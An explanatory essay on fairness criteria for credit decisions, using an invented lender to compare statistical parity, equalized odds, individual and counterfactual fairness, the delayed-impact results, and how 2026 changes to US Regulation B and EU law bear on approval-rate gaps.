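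Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) concerns yes-or-no predictions. With unequal base rates, an imperfect predictor cannot have equal TPRs, equal FPRs and equal repayment rates among approved applicants. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds that an approved applicant repays = (TPR / FPR) × p / (1 − p).

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), so the share of approved applicants who would repay has to differ when the groups' base rates differ. With a TPR of 71.2% and an FPR of 28% in both groups, 89% of approved applicants in A would repay, compared with 81% in B.

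Kleinberg and colleagues also show that all three of their conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. They do not say which condition to give up.

### Individual fairness

All the criteria so far compare averages over groups. Individual fairness compares people. In the version of Dwork and colleagues, someone first has to specify a distance d(x, y) between any two applicants, which says how different they are for the purpose of the decision. The lender's rule M gives each applicant a chance of approval, and for every pair it must satisfy

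D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y),

where D, in a yes-or-no decision, is the difference between the two chances. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition.

Suppose the distance between two applicants is the difference in their probability of repaying. Applicants in leaves 2 and 3 are then 0.3 apart, but the tree always approves applicants in leaf 2 and never approves those in leaf 3, so it violates the condition. A rule that approved people with probability 0.9 in leaf 1, 0.7 in leaf 2 and 0.4 in leaf 3 would satisfy the condition and would approve 76% of A and 62.5% of B.

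No rule that is fair in this sense can have a larger gap. Dwork and colleagues prove that, provided no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest possible gap equals the earthmover distance between the groups, which is the least movement needed to turn one group's distribution into the other's. Giving A the same mix of leaves as B requires moving 5% of A from leaf 1 to leaf 2, a distance of 0.2, and 25% from leaf 1 to leaf 3, a distance of 0.5. The total is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.135, the same 13.5 points. Individual fairness therefore guarantees approximate parity only when the groups are close under the chosen metric.

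When the two groups are far apart, requiring both statistical parity and individual fairness can rule out every useful decision rule. Individual fairness requires that applicants in the same leaf have the same chance of a loan, because the distance between them is zero. If the lender also never gives a riskier applicant a better chance than a safer one, parity in this example forces it to give all 1,000 people the same chance. The exchange avoids this lottery but violates individual fairness, because an applicant in leaf 2 has a 50% chance of a loan in group A and is certain of one in group B.

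Dwork and colleagues describe a similar case in which an advertiser offers better loan terms to people with high credit scores and worse terms to people with low scores. A minority makes up a tenth of the population, and 90% of its members have low scores, compared with 10% of everyone else. Parity would eliminate the distinction between the two offers. But without parity, a hostile advertiser could replace the worse offer with an insulting message and drive away most of the minority while keeping most other customers. Individual fairness would permit this because it allows very different treatment of people who are sufficiently dissimilar.

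"Fairness Through Awareness" proposes a compromise that keeps parity and the Lipschitz condition within each group, but relaxes the condition between groups. The method matches members of the minority to members of the majority so that the total distance is as small as possible, then treats the minority members like their matches. This prevents careless or malicious selection within the minority.

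Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, replies that the two approaches need not express opposing principles. Choosing a metric already involves deciding which differences between people should count. Imagine a bank whose records show that men repaid more often than women. If the bank finds that its clerks gave men more leeway on deadlines, it can require parity, or it can keep individual fairness and adjust the metric so that a woman with late payments counts as similar to a man without them. If it attributes the difference to personal choices, it can use an unadjusted metric or require equal calibration. Binns concludes that the real disagreement is about why the groups differ. (He drew partly on an 11-point difference between men and women in the German Credit data, where the sex code is unreliable.)

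This argument is persuasive about principles, but someone still has to justify the metric. To make the invented groups equivalent while keeping the order of risk within each, the bank would have to treat everyone in B's leaf 2, where 70% repay, as similar to people in A's leaf 1, where 90% repay. That would correct an error if the records understated how reliable B is. But the repayment rates in the example are correct, so the bank would have to justify the adjustment with a view about who should bear the consequences of the difference. Individual fairness with such a metric agrees with parity because the bank has built parity into the metric.

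### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask whether the same person would have received the same decision as a member of another group. Answering requires a causal model, a set of equations that says how group membership and unobserved background factors U produce the features X. A decision is counterfactually fair if, for an applicant with features x in group a,

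P(Ŷ_{G←a}(U) = y | X = x, G = a) = P(Ŷ_{G←b}(U) = y | X = x, G = a),

for every decision y and every other group b. The left side describes the applicant as she is. For the right side, one infers her background factors from what is known about her, changes her group in the equations, and works out what her features and the decision would then have been. If belonging to B makes a weak account more likely, for instance through lower pay, her account might have been healthy had she belonged to A.

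Ignoring group membership G does not guarantee fairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers and members of one race both prefer red cars. Members of that race have no more accidents than anyone else, but an insurer that sets prices by car colour alone charges them more. Under a linear model, including race in the calculation removes the problem.

Like statistical parity, counterfactual fairness rules out the perfect predictor that Hardt and colleagues defended. If prejudiced employers leave members of one group without work and some of those members default as a result, then group membership is a cause of default, and a lender that predicts default perfectly carries the injustice into its credit decisions.

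In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that counterfactual fairness hardly differs from statistical parity. First, if the background factors are independent of the group, a counterfactually fair rule has the same distribution of decisions in every group, which is parity. Second, they argue that anyone with a rule that satisfies parity can make it counterfactually fair by declaring the rule's own output to be the background factor U and basing the decision on U. Changing the group in this model doesn't change U, so the decision stays the same.

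Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, accepts the first half for a special case and rejects the second. Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, objects that labelling a quantity U does not make it a cause. His counterexample standardises a feature within each group, so that each applicant's score is her position relative to her own group. The scores have the same distribution in both groups and therefore satisfy parity. Whether an applicant would keep her score in the other group depends on how the feature value she would have in one group correlates with the value she would have in the other. No data can reveal this correlation, because nobody is observed in both groups.

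Suppose a lender with finely graded scores approves the top 70% of each group. If every applicant would have the same rank as a member of the other group, the rule is counterfactually fair. If applicants' ranks in one group were unrelated to their ranks in the other, 30% of those approved would have been refused had they belonged to the other group. Approval rates, repayment records and even experimental results would be the same in both cases.

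Silva is right about the second half. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they let the designer choose the causal model, and they cite earlier work showing that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the model is fixed. But a lender that is free to choose any causal model can pass the test without learning anything about its applicants.

The first half still gives auditors a usable test. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves it for a well-known case about sex and university admissions, assuming no hidden common causes. Under that assumption, an overall gap in admission rates rules out counterfactual fairness even if the university treats men and women alike within each department, because sex may influence which department people apply to. For the invented lender, a 25-point gap would also rule it out if applicants' background factors were independent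 of their group. That is a strong assumption because people choose whether to apply. If members of B applied only when they had unusually steady incomes, the two groups of applicants would differ in background factors even if the wider populations did not.

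## Whether lenders should, and legally may, equalise approval rates

If belonging to group B weakens people's accounts, someone may owe them a remedy, but not necessarily the lender, and the remedy need not be a loan. The invented bank can reach statistical parity in several ways, which would cut its profit by between $6,000 and $90,000. Whether it should do so depends on why B repays less often and whether more loans would benefit B, while the legality depends mostly on the method it uses.

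### If the groups are really alike

In *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the quality a decision-maker cares about from the data used as a proxy for it. A lender cares how reliable people are with borrowed money, but has only a file of account balances and past loans. Some people assume that the file reflects reliability accurately, a view they call "what you see is what you get". Others hold the view they call "we're all equal", which is that the groups are essentially alike in reliability, so any difference between their files must come from how the data arose.

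The argument for parity is simple if reliable people are equally common in both groups. Loans should go to reliable people, so the same share of each group should get a loan. A lender that approves 80% of one group and 55% of the other has misjudged some applicants.

A lender can partly check whether its data make B look riskier than it is. If they do, B's borrowers will repay more often than A's borrowers with the same score. In the running example, both groups repay at the same rate in every leaf, so the data do not misstate B's risk. In the audit by Coots and colleagues, the rebuilt risk model's errors gave a reason to lend to more women, but not to more Black applicants, because the model underestimated Black applicants' risk.

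The check treats repayment as the true measure of a borrower's reliability, which favours the lender. If B's borrowers default because they are charged higher interest, their records will make them look unreliable even though the loan terms caused the defaults.

The argument also requires applicants from each group to have the same spread of risk. Equal average reliability is not enough, nor is an equal spread of risk among the town's residents.

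### If injustice explains the difference

Friedler and colleagues also describe a weaker reading of "we're all equal". On this reading, the groups may really differ in what matters for the decision, but only because of circumstances their members could not control, such as a bad local school, and decision-makers should ignore those differences. Someone who holds this view can accept that B repays less often.

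Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, examine this reasoning. They complain that many arguments for parity sound moral but either lack support from moral philosophy or turn out to be purely mathematical. The principle they reconstruct is that a decision-maker should enforce parity if, and only if, the groups' predictive features differ because of measurement error or unjust social disparities. For the invented bank, the argument from injustice would run as follows:

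1. B repays less often because its applicants more often have weak accounts and want long loans.
2. They do so because of an injustice, such as discrimination in pay.
3. A lender should not let people lose loans because of an injustice they have suffered.
4. The lender should therefore approve B at the rate B would have reached without the injustice, which is A's rate.

The example is built so that B's accounts and loan lengths explain its lower repayment rate. Whether injustice explains the accounts is a question about wages, inheritance and past lending, which lenders cannot answer from loan files. Injustice may also explain only part of the difference. Suppose that without it 45% of B would have had healthy accounts, rather than 30%, and that applicants with weak accounts still split between short and long loans as they do now. The tree would then approve about 65% of B, and the argument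 would support that rate rather than the 80% that statistical parity requires.

The claim about the lender's duty is the most contested. The bank did not set B's wages, but lenders may have contributed to the difference by refusing loans to B's parents, and a refusal today can prolong the injustice. For example, someone with low pay who cannot borrow for a car may be unable to reach a better job. This gives a lender some reason to help, but it doesn't establish that the lender should bear the whole cost.

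Even if the lender has a duty, equal rates may be the wrong way to fulfil it. Hertweck and colleagues test their reconstructed principle on two counterexamples and reject it as a universal rule. For example, if a city unjustly puts its polluting factories near B's homes and B develops more lung disease, hospitals should treat a larger share of B than of A. The difference in health is unjust, but treating the two groups at equal rates would make things worse.

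In *Group Fairness: Independence Revisited*, Räz (2021) defends parity by reexamining the objections of Dwork and colleagues and of Hardt and colleagues, and finds the case against it rather weak. Parity rules out a perfect predictor, so it does conflict with accuracy. But anyone who thinks the outcomes themselves reflect injustice expected this conflict and will not accept accuracy as the test of fairness. Parity allows careless selection within B but doesn't require it, and the lender in the 60-for-60 exchange chose B's borrowers with care. These replies work if parity is one consideration among several, but not if it is meant as a complete definition of fairness.

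### A fair predictor that violates parity

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a perfectly fair predictor can still violate parity. He imagines people divided between two rooms. Each person holds a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor uses each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. It has the best possible evidence and applies the same rule to everybody, regardless of room, so it is hard to name anyone it treats unfairly.

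If the labels matched the leaves of the invented tree, and the rooms had the same mix as groups A and B, the predictor would call heads for 80% of one room and 55% of the other. The rates can differ even when both rooms have the same expected number of heads. For example, one room might have twelve people whose coins have a 75% chance of heads and eight whose coins have a 12.5% chance, while the other has ten people with coins at 60% and ten at 40%. Each room would average ten heads, but the predictor would call heads for twelve people in the first and ten in the second. Hedden applies the same test to a range of statistical criteria and concludes that only calibration within groups could be a necessary condition of fairness.

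This is a good argument against reading an approval gap as proof that a predictor is unfair, but it does not answer the argument from injustice. In the coin example, the biases of people's coins do not result from unfair treatment, such as being underpaid by an employer, and the predictions do not decide who gets a loan. Even if a bank's predictions are as fair as the coin-reader's, people can still disagree about whether it should lend on predictions alone.

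### Who pays, and for what

Another common objection is that parity treats a symptom. Equal approval rates do not change B's wages or account balances, so the same gap will reappear in the next round of applications. This objection would not be decisive if loans helped people recover from the underlying disadvantage, but approval rates alone cannot show whether they do.

The objection is stronger because the people from A who lose their loans in the 60-for-60 exchange all have weak accounts, so they are among the people in A least likely to have profited from any injustice to B. The bank could instead leave A's loans alone and approve 100 more people from B's leaf 3, at an average loss of $300 each. A public guarantee that covered the bank's $30,000 loss on those loans would give B the same credit and spread the cost over all taxpayers.

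A lender can also satisfy parity without lending to anyone new. If it cuts approvals in A to 330 people, all from leaf 1, it approves 55% of each group. It then refuses 150 people in A whom the original tree would have approved, and approves nobody new in B. Philosophers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) criticises methods that achieve group fairness in this way. Someone who wants parity because it would bring B more credit should object too.

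### When a loan leaves the borrower worse off

Most arguments for parity assume that approval is a benefit. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, examine that assumption with a model in which a loan changes the borrower's credit score. Repayment raises the score, default lowers it by more, and people whom the lender refuses keep the score they had. In an experiment with TransUnion scores, they assumed a gain of 75 points for repayment and a loss of 150 for default. Someone who repays with probability p can then expect a change of

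75p − 150(1 − p)

points, which is positive only if p is above 2/3. The invented bank earns money on average only if p is above 0.7. Since the bank's cut-off is higher than the borrower's, a bank that simply maximises profit never makes a loan that it should expect to lower the borrower's score. A bank that has to satisfy parity may have to make some.

With these figures, a loan raises the expected score by 52.5 points in leaf 1 and 7.5 points in leaf 2, and lowers it by 60 points in leaf 3. The results below are averages over all 400 applicants from B, including those the bank refuses.

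| Rule | Approved in B | Average score change in B | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf 1 only, no parity | 120 | +15.8 | $96,000 |
| Original tree, no parity | 220 | +17.6 | $96,000 |
| Parity at 55% | 220 | +17.6 | $90,000 |
| Parity at 60% | 240 | +14.6 | $90,000 |
| Parity at 70% (60-for-60 exchange) | 280 | +8.6 | $78,000 |
| Parity at 80% | 320 | +2.6 | $66,000 |
| Approve everyone | 400 | −9.4 | $6,000 |

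Liu and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. As a lender works down from a group's safest applicants, the group's average score first rises and then falls, because each new borrower is riskier than the last. Parity helps the poorer group if it makes an overcautious lender approve more people who are likely to repay, but harms the group if it pushes approvals well past the point where the average score starts to fall.

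In the example, B does best at an approval rate of 55%. Parity leaves B better off than approving only leaf 1 would if the common rate is between 30% and about 58%, and worse off if the rate is higher. Above about 84%, B's average score is lower than if nobody in the group had borrowed. The bank has no financial reason to choose 55% over 60%, since it earns $90,000 at either rate. Liu and colleagues found that equal opportunity can also either help or harm, so parity is not the only criterion with this weakness.

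The conclusion depends heavily on how much a default lowers the borrower's score. If a default lowered it by only 75 points, as much as repayment raises it, a loan in leaf 3 would lower the expected score by 15 points instead of 60. Approving everyone in B would still raise the group's average by almost 19 points, although the original tree would raise it by 25.5. The model also leaves out the benefit of what the loan is used for, such as buying a car or paying a medical bill, which may matter far more than the score. It also assumes that a refusal changes nothing, although a person the bank turns away may borrow from a worse lender.

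Outcomes also differ between individuals, which an average doesn't show. Of the 60 additional borrowers from B in the exchange, 24 repay and gain 75 points each, and the original tree would have refused them all. The other 36 lose 150 points each. All 60 applied for the loan, and some people would say that a bank should not protect adults from their own decisions to apply. That argument is weaker if the bank knows the odds and the applicants do not.

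### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

US law has never required lenders to approve groups at equal rates. The main federal statute on lending discrimination is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a non-profit organisation, is now in court over the Act's meaning. NFHA's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes Congress's purpose for the Act, which was to make credit "equally available to all creditworthy customers". That purpose is closer to equal opportunity than to parity, because it does not cover people who would default.

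Approval rates have mattered in a more limited way, through the doctrine of disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognised the doctrine for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and the Federal Reserve Board brought it into lending in 1977 as the "effects test" in Regulation B, the rules that implement the 1974 Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which removed the test from Regulation B, describes how it worked. A practice that looked neutral could be unlawful if it had a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group. The lender had a defence if the practice met a legitimate business need that less disparate means could not reasonably meet as well.

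The invented tree would have had a fair chance of passing this test. Its approval rates are far enough apart to raise the issue, but loan length predicts repayment, so the bank has a business reason to ask about it. The two sides would then argue over whether the tree that uses guarantors, which has no gap but is less profitable, serves the bank's needs "as well". A lender that lost such a case would have to change the practice, but would not have to bring the gap to zero.

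The four-fifths rule helps to decide which gaps deserve that kind of scrutiny. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued in 1978 for hiring and promotion. The agencies said they would generally regard a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. An employer whose rates fell below that threshold could still defend its test as job-related. Smaller differences could also count as adverse impact if they were both statistically and practically significant.

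Lenders and their consultants borrowed the four-fifths ratio as a rule of thumb. The invented tree fails it, with a ratio of 0.69. To pass with A's approvals unchanged, the bank would have to approve 64% of B, or 256 people, 36 more than it does now. The approval gap would still be 16 points, so the bank could pass the four-fifths rule and remain far from statistical parity.

### Separate thresholds and disparate treatment

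Setting a separate threshold for each group is the cheapest way for a bank to reach parity, but also the most exposed to legal challenge. In the 60-for-60 exchange, the bank refuses half of A's applicants in leaf 2 but none of B's. If the groups are races or sexes, the bank has treated the refused applicants differently because of a protected attribute, which is disparate treatment even though the bank meant to help B.

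The official commentary on Regulation B allows scoring systems to use age as a predictive factor, provided that they do not count an elderly applicant's age against them. "Besides age, no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable," according to the version the CFPB published in 2026. A lender whose statistically sound model marks down applicants for being young may therefore be acting lawfully in the United States. Many experiments on credit data measure the gap between people under 25 and everyone else, because their datasets record age. Their results are better evidence of what a lender loses by imposing parity than of what a US lender would have to fix.

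For-profit lenders used to have one lawful way to take race or sex into account openly, which was to set up a special purpose credit programme for a class of people who would otherwise probably get no credit, or get it only on worse terms than usual. The invented bank might have offered smaller loans to members of B whom it refuses using its tree. Under the 2026 rule, a for-profit lender may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for such a programme. To use another protected attribute, it must have evidence that each participant would otherwise have gone without credit because of that attribute.

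The remaining option is to choose a different rule that ignores G in every individual decision, such as the tree with guarantors, but the legality of this has become less certain. The new commentary prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies for a protected attribute if the lender designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that basis. Because the prohibition covers advantaging, a bank that adopted the guarantor question because it raises B's approval rate could be accused of using the question as a proxy for B. The bank could answer that guarantors predict repayment, and that it merely chose, from two useful questions, the one that produced the smaller disparity.

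Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep measuring the demographic effects of their policies. It declined to add anything to the rule, saying in part that the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

### The 2026 amendment to Regulation B

The Bureau published the amendment in the Federal Register on 22 April 2026 (document 2026-07804), and it took effect on 21 July 2026. The amendment followed an executive order of April 2025 that made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for the effects test. The Bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged.

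The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The Court said that a statute must be read this way when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the state of mind behind them, and when that reading fits the statute's purpose. The Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling, which describes a result. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other attributes, and the CFPB finds no language about results in it. In the CFPB's view, the Federal Reserve Board had relied only on congressional committee reports, which are not law.

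Opponents reply that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs* to describe what disparate impact covers, and that Congress wrote the lending statute soon afterwards with that case in mind. They also point out that in 2015 the Court read a second section of the Fair Housing Act, on property loans, to cover disparate impact, although that section has no wording about results either. The Bureau answers that this section appears next to an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless without disparate-impact liability, and that the lending statute contains nothing similar.

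Some of the remaining arguments are weaker than they look. The statute requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, and opponents infer that it must cover unintentional discrimination. But lenders can also violate the statute by accidentally failing to send required notices, so the clause would have a use even if the law covered only intentional discrimination. NFHA notes that bills to limit liability to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997. Their failure is consistent with Congress wanting to keep disparate impact, but they may have failed for other reasons.

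The courts have not settled whether this statute allows disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. By the Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims, with little analysis of the statute's text, and two others have assumed without deciding that the statute allows them.

The Bureau also fears that the threat of liability pushes lenders to balance their approvals by race or sex, and so to commit the discrimination the statute forbids. The running example shows that this pressure is real for a lender that aims at equal rates, because the cheapest way to reach them is to treat applicants differently by group. But the old test did not require equal rates. A lender could satisfy it without balancing approvals, by dropping a requirement that did little to predict repayment. Opponents of the change also complained that the Bureau gave no example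 of a lender that had considered race or sex to avoid liability.

Opponents also argued that lending differs from university admissions, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 against the use of race, because a loan to one applicant does not prevent a loan to another. That is true of a bank that can lend more, but not of the invented bank when it has only 700 loans to give.

### Lawsuits, mortgages and state law

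NFHA and three other plaintiffs sued the Bureau in Washington on 27 May 2026. Two of them, the companies BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders find and reduce disparities in their models. They say they have already lost work as lenders adjust to the amendment. They have an interest in saying so, but if it is true, some lenders were looking for less discriminatory models mainly because of the law.

The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the amendment while the case continues, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, so lenders must follow it for now. Written arguments are due to run until 12 January 2027. According to the blog, the losing side will probably appeal, and the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well side with the Bureau. The National Consumer Law Center's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National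 Urban League and an association of community development organisations filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. The Center and the Legal Defense Fund represent them.

The amendment does not end disparate-impact claims against lenders. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* explains which claims remain. A borrower can still argue that the 1974 statute covers disparate impact, but would have to persuade a court to reject the Bureau's reading. Mortgages and other home-related loans also fall under the Fair Housing Act, where the 2015 decision still stands. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but repeal would not overturn the Court's interpretation of the statute.

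For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, much now depends on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong laws, and adds that Maryland wrote protection against discriminatory effects into its fair housing law in May 2026. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. NFHA (2026) reports that in September 2026 fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would continue to enforce civil rights protections. The guidance also covers lending.

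*Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the association has asked a federal court to strike the rule down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. The conflict would be serious if lenders could close a gap in approval rates only by setting thresholds by race. It is much less serious if they can find another neutral rule that predicts repayment about as well, and research on equally accurate models suggests that they often can. It would become serious again if federal authorities treated the search itself as intentional discrimination.

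### European Union

EU law does not require equal approval rates either. Directives of 2000 and 2004 prohibit discrimination by race and by sex, respectively, in the supply of goods and services, including credit. They also prohibit indirect discrimination, where a neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. This rule resembles disparate impact and, like the old US test, allows a lender to justify a gap. No EU directive gives similar protection against age discrimination outside employment, although national laws may.

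The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud, and adds duties for the people who build and use them. Developers must examine the training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against any they find. The Act sets no limit on the approval gap and does not require any particular fairness criterion. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

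The Act also allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin, under strict conditions, where they need it to detect and correct bias. A European developer that meets those conditions could measure a gap in approval rates between ethnic groups directly, whereas US lenders usually have to estimate applicants' ethnic origin for loans other than mortgages.

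## Why the criterion needs a fixed set of class labels

To measure an approval gap, an analyst counts the approvals in each group, divides by the number of applicants in that group and compares the rates. Chu, Wang and Zhang (2024) argue in *Fairness in Large Language Models* that this works because credit models give every applicant a class label, and that it doesn't work for language models, which mostly produce text.

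Their example is a decision tree trained on the German Credit data, which gives each person a good or bad predicted rating. One can then check whether men and women are equally likely to get a good one. (The file's sex code is unreliable, but the argument works just as well with age.) Written out, it has four steps:

1. To test for statistical parity, one counts how many members of each group receive each class label.
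2. A decision tree gives every applicant one label from a short list, so the count is possible.
3. Language models usually generate or interpret text instead of choosing from a list.
4. Statistical parity is therefore undefined for language models.

The conclusion is too broad because step 3 describes how people usually use language models, not what the models can do. A bank could give a language model the 1,000 invented applications and tell it to answer only "approve" or "deny". The model's approval gap would then be as well defined as the tree's. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) note in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that researchers already use language models as classifiers this way, although it is not the models' main use. The argument shows only that the count needs a list of possible results, whatever kind of model produces them.

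### Decisions and recorded outcomes

"Class label" is also ambiguous in credit data, where it can mean the decision (Ŷ) or the recorded outcome (Y). Statistical parity needs only the decision. A lender needs recorded outcomes to train a decision tree, but an auditor can count the tree's approvals without them, and could do the same for a loan officer who decides by instinct.

*Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) examines what thirteen fairness criteria presuppose. For statistical parity, it lists a decision on each case and a group to which the case already belongs. Equalized odds and sufficiency also need recorded outcomes, because in the credit example they compare decisions with repayment. The paper studies text about invented people, such as a fictional chief executive, who belong to no group until the model writes them.

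### What the count presupposes

Comparing approval rates relies on several conditions that are easy to overlook when the only results are "approve" and "deny":

- Someone has listed the possible results in advance.
- The list is the same for every group.
- Each case gets exactly one result from the list.
- A given result is worth the same to whoever receives it.
- One can count the cases and tell which group each belongs to.

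The rates can still be calculated if a result is worth more to some people than to others, but equal rates then no longer mean that the groups did equally well. The invented tree meets all these conditions because the example leaves out everything that could violate them, but real lenders often fail to meet them.

### Two labels or three

After the 60-for-60 exchange, the lender approves 70% of each group. Suppose it charges two interest rates. It gives the low rate to all 360 applicants in A with healthy accounts, but to only 80 of the 120 such applicants in B. Its other borrowers pay the high rate.

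| Decision (Ŷ) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approve at the low rate | 360 (60%) | 80 (20%) |
| Approve at the high rate | 60 (10%) | 200 (50%) |
| Deny | 180 (30%) | 120 (30%) |

With two labels, "approve" and "deny", the lender satisfies parity exactly. With three, it is far from parity. The measure that Dwork and colleagues use, half the sum of the absolute differences, gives

½ × (|0.60 − 0.20| + |0.10 − 0.50| + |0.30 − 0.30|) = 0.40,

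or 40 percentage points. Part of this comes from treating people with healthy accounts differently by group. If the lender gave all of them the low rate, the shares would be 60% and 30%, and the measure would fall to 30 points.

Splitting a label into finer ones can never reduce the measured difference between the groups, and merging labels can never increase it. If a lender used the single label "received a reply", the difference would be zero. If it gave each of the 1,000 applicants a separate label recording their exact terms, nobody in A would share a label with anyone in B, and the difference would be the maximum of 100 points. Neither number would help an auditor. A useful list of labels separates the results that matter to applicants while leaving many people under each label. Fixing the list before looking at the results also helps, because a lender that chooses it afterwards can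 merge the labels that reveal a gap.

The list of class labels can also differ between groups, as when a credit card company steers group A towards a cheap card and group B towards an expensive one. Equal approval rates would then be for different products, so comparing the groups properly would require a common list that includes both cards.

### Loan size

Approvals can also differ greatly in value. In 2019 Apple faced complaints that its new credit card offered men higher limits than women. Fairlearn's *Credit Loan Decisions*, a tutorial for an open-source fairness toolkit, reports that some husbands received limits 10 to 20 times as high as their wives', even though the couples had joint assets. Counting approvals would not reveal this difference, because both spouses got the card.

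One response is to count a smaller loan than requested as a denial. The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of US Households in 2025* (2026) includes such cases in its "denial rate", which was 54% for Black applicants in 2025, more than twice the rate for White applicants. This broader label captures a harm that approval rates miss, but it puts someone who asked for $10,000 and got $9,000 in the same category as someone who got nothing. It also depends on how much people ask for, since a cautious applicant who requests $9,000 and receives it counts as fully approved.

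### Counteroffers

Lenders often respond to an application with a counteroffer, which is an offer of a different loan. US mortgage lenders must report the outcome of each application under one of a few labels, such as denied, withdrawn, or approved but not accepted. Under the CFPB's *§ 1003.4 Compilation of reportable data*, the lender reports the application as denied if the applicant declines the counteroffer or doesn't reply. If the applicant agrees to go ahead, the lender reports whatever happens to the application on the new terms. Two applicants who receive the same counteroffer can therefore get different labels.

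Suppose the invented lender, using its original tree, offers a short loan to everyone in leaf 3, all of whom asked for a long one. Half the people in each group accept and get the loan, 60 from A and 90 from B.

| How the count treats a counteroffer | Approval rate, A | Approval rate, B | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a denial | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| As an approval if the applicant accepts | 90% | 77.5% | 12.5 points |
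| As an approval | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The gap under the reporting rule also depends on the applicants' choices. If only 60 people from B accepted, the gap would be 20 points, even though the lender made the same offers.

Counting every counteroffer as an approval seems the least defensible choice. If someone asked for a long loan because its payments are lower, offering a short one may amount to a refusal. More of B's applicants are in this position, so the zero in the table would hide a real difference. But counting every counteroffer as a denial ignores 150 people who accepted one and borrowed.

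Giving each application exactly one label requires further rules. If a mortgage lender closes a file because documents are missing and sends the applicant a formal notice of adverse action for that reason, it may report the application as either incomplete or denied. Two lenders that handle applications identically can therefore report different denial rates. Withdrawn applications raise a similar problem if the only labels are "approved" and "denied", because the auditor has to leave them out or mislabel them.

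### Who gets counted

The mortgage data cover only applications, so they leave out people the lender discouraged from applying. The invented lender described earlier closed its whole gap by discouraging 125 people in B from applying. US law forbids lenders to discourage applicants on a prohibited basis. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the 2026 amendment narrowed this ban to focus on statements of intent to discriminate. The negative impression a lender's marketing leaves on consumers matters much less under the new rule.

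The Federal Reserve found that 33% of US adults applied for credit in 2025, and that Black and Hispanic adults applied at similar rates to White and Asian adults. So there is little sign that one group stays away from the whole market more than another, but these figures don't show whom a particular lender discourages, since people who avoid one lender may apply to another.

An auditor also has to know each applicant's group, a requirement that *Fair Enough* (2023) lists among the limitations of research on group fairness. US lenders often have to estimate it, and mistakes distort the gap. Suppose an auditor of the original tree randomly assigns 10% of each group to the other group. Of the 580 people recorded as A (540 from A and 40 from B), the lender approved 454, or 78.3%. Of the 420 recorded as B, it approved 246, or 58.6%. The measured gap would be about 20 points instead of 25. Random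 errors like these always make a gap look smaller, as long as most people end up in the right group. Errors that depend on income or address could make it look smaller or larger.

### "Default" is a chosen label too

Someone has to choose the labels for recorded outcomes too, even though outcomes look more objective than decisions. Fairlearn defines default as failing to make payments within a 30-day window, whereas Hardt and colleagues used 90 days. A borrower who was once 40 days late and then paid in full would be a defaulter under the first definition but not the second. Fairlearn's tutorial also has no data on personal loans, so it uses missed credit card payments in Taiwan as a proxy for personal loan defaults.

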